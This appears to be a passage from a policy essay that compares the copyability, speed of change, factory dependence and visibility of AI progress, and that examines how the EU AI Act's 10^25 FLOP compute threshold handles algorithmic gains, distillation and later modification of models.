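One proposal for forecasting is to ignore the labels and look at the properties that usually come with them. Software is usually cheap to copy, quick to change, independent of factories and hard for outsiders to see, while hardware is usually the opposite. The table shows some cases in which these properties don't all occur together.

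| Item | Cheap to copy? | Quick to change? | Needs a factory? | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a file | Yes | Yes, though a new training run can take months | No | Hardly |
| FPGA configuration | Yes, for chips of the same type | Quick to load, slow to write | No | Hardly |
| Design of a chip not yet made | Yes | Fairly | Yes, before it has any effect | Once somebody orders the chips |
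| Weights etched into a chip | No | No | Yes | To the factory, at least |
| Learned settings that nobody can copy | No | Yes | No | Hardly |
| A person's laboratory skill | No | No | No | Hardly |

The best argument for the proposal is that these properties affect outcomes forecasters care about. How easily a dangerous ability can be copied affects how far it spreads, and the speed of change affects how long people have to prepare. Dependence on factories gives governments and suppliers a chance to refuse, and visibility determines whether anyone gets a warning. The labels "hardware" and "software" can mislead on all of these. The analogue device's abilities can't leave the machine, but the fixed-chips reading counts its settings as software, which might lead someone to expect the abilities to spread like a file. Laboratory skill is also slow to pass on, and lacking it was one of the obstacles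 the novices faced in the trial. A forecaster who asked only whether they needed new hardware would have missed that obstacle.

Forethought also relies on these properties in practice. It orders its loops by how long each takes and considers who would gain power from them. Whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company, could control an explosion driven by software. One that also depended on new chip technology would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some influence, because their companies supply the chip industry. Greenblatt and Mallen worry about losing the delay and warning that factories provide, which is also a concern about properties and doesn't depend on what the factories are called.

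One objection is that the list is arbitrary. It includes the cost of copying weights but not the cost of producing them the first time, which the methods reading is largely meant to account for. A forecaster could add a fifth property, but it is unclear where the list should stop.

A more serious objection is that a forecaster who abandoned the labels "hardware" and "software" would lose most of the available data. Researchers have measured past progress by separating compute from methods, and nobody has a comparable record of how fast AI improves through changes that are easy to copy or hard to see. These properties also change with technology. On mortal computers, for example, weights would no longer be easy to copy.

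These objections show that the properties can't replace the labels in estimating how fast AI will improve, but the objections matter less when working out what would follow from an estimate. The important facts about the data centre are that the configuration could spread to every similar chip in a day and that outsiders might not notice, and calling the configuration software or hardware adds nothing to them.

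### Rules that count compute

Where the line between hardware and software falls matters for rules that use compute to identify risky models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Developers must presume that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, still gives that figure.

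The Act's presumption is closest to the methods reading because it treats a model's abilities as a product of the compute spent on its weights, so it misses the gains that reading counts as software. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year over those two years, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would take only about 1.1 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the end. A developer could then match the older model without triggering the presumption. This estimate is rough because the rates are uncertain and vary with scale.

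On the fixed-chips reading, the same rule covers only some software progress. If a company's three-month run takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a two-year run on the same chips takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold. A run in the rewired data centre could cross it too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. If rewiring raised the peak speed tenfold and nothing else changed, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become one of 2 × 10²⁵. A better algorithm that used the original compute to produce a model as good as those from the larger runs would leave the count at 2 × 10²⁴.

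The Commission also lets developers leave the compute that trained a teacher model out of the count when they distil a student from it, although they must include the compute used to generate any private synthetic data. A student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the line even if its teacher took fifty times as much. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected changes made after the main training run improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. A company might therefore make a model much more capable and remain far below that limit.

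The Act is concerned with the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not regard that as a fixed level of ability. A threshold meant to pick out the leaders therefore has to rise as the largest training runs grow. If the danger began at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, it would make sense for the Commission to lower the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. A single threshold cannot both pick out the most advanced models and catch those that better methods have made dangerous. Raising it would spare developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also let through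 more of the dangerous ones.

Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold and add other measures in response to developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. A 2025 external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes regular reviews with expert advice. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

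The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold. That makes the Act less vulnerable to software progress than the 10²⁵ figure alone suggests, but somebody first has to notice what the model can do. Developers allocate compute before training and can warn the Commission in advance, but a model's abilities are harder to know early. According to the Act's explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after its release.

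Sanderson and colleagues recommend that governments also monitor and try to anticipate research on algorithms, because limits on hardware cannot prevent every gain. They do not conclude that such limits are useless, and they quote the chief executive of DeepSeek, who said his company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, not money. Monitoring algorithms would be harder than counting chips, since a useful idea may fit on a page and the company that found it has commercial reasons to keep it secret.

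The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is that developers count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. However, developers may leave out compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that led to a more efficient training technique. If AI systems ran the experiments and applied the lessons to the next model without human involvement, this exception might not apply, and the compute used in those experiments might count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.
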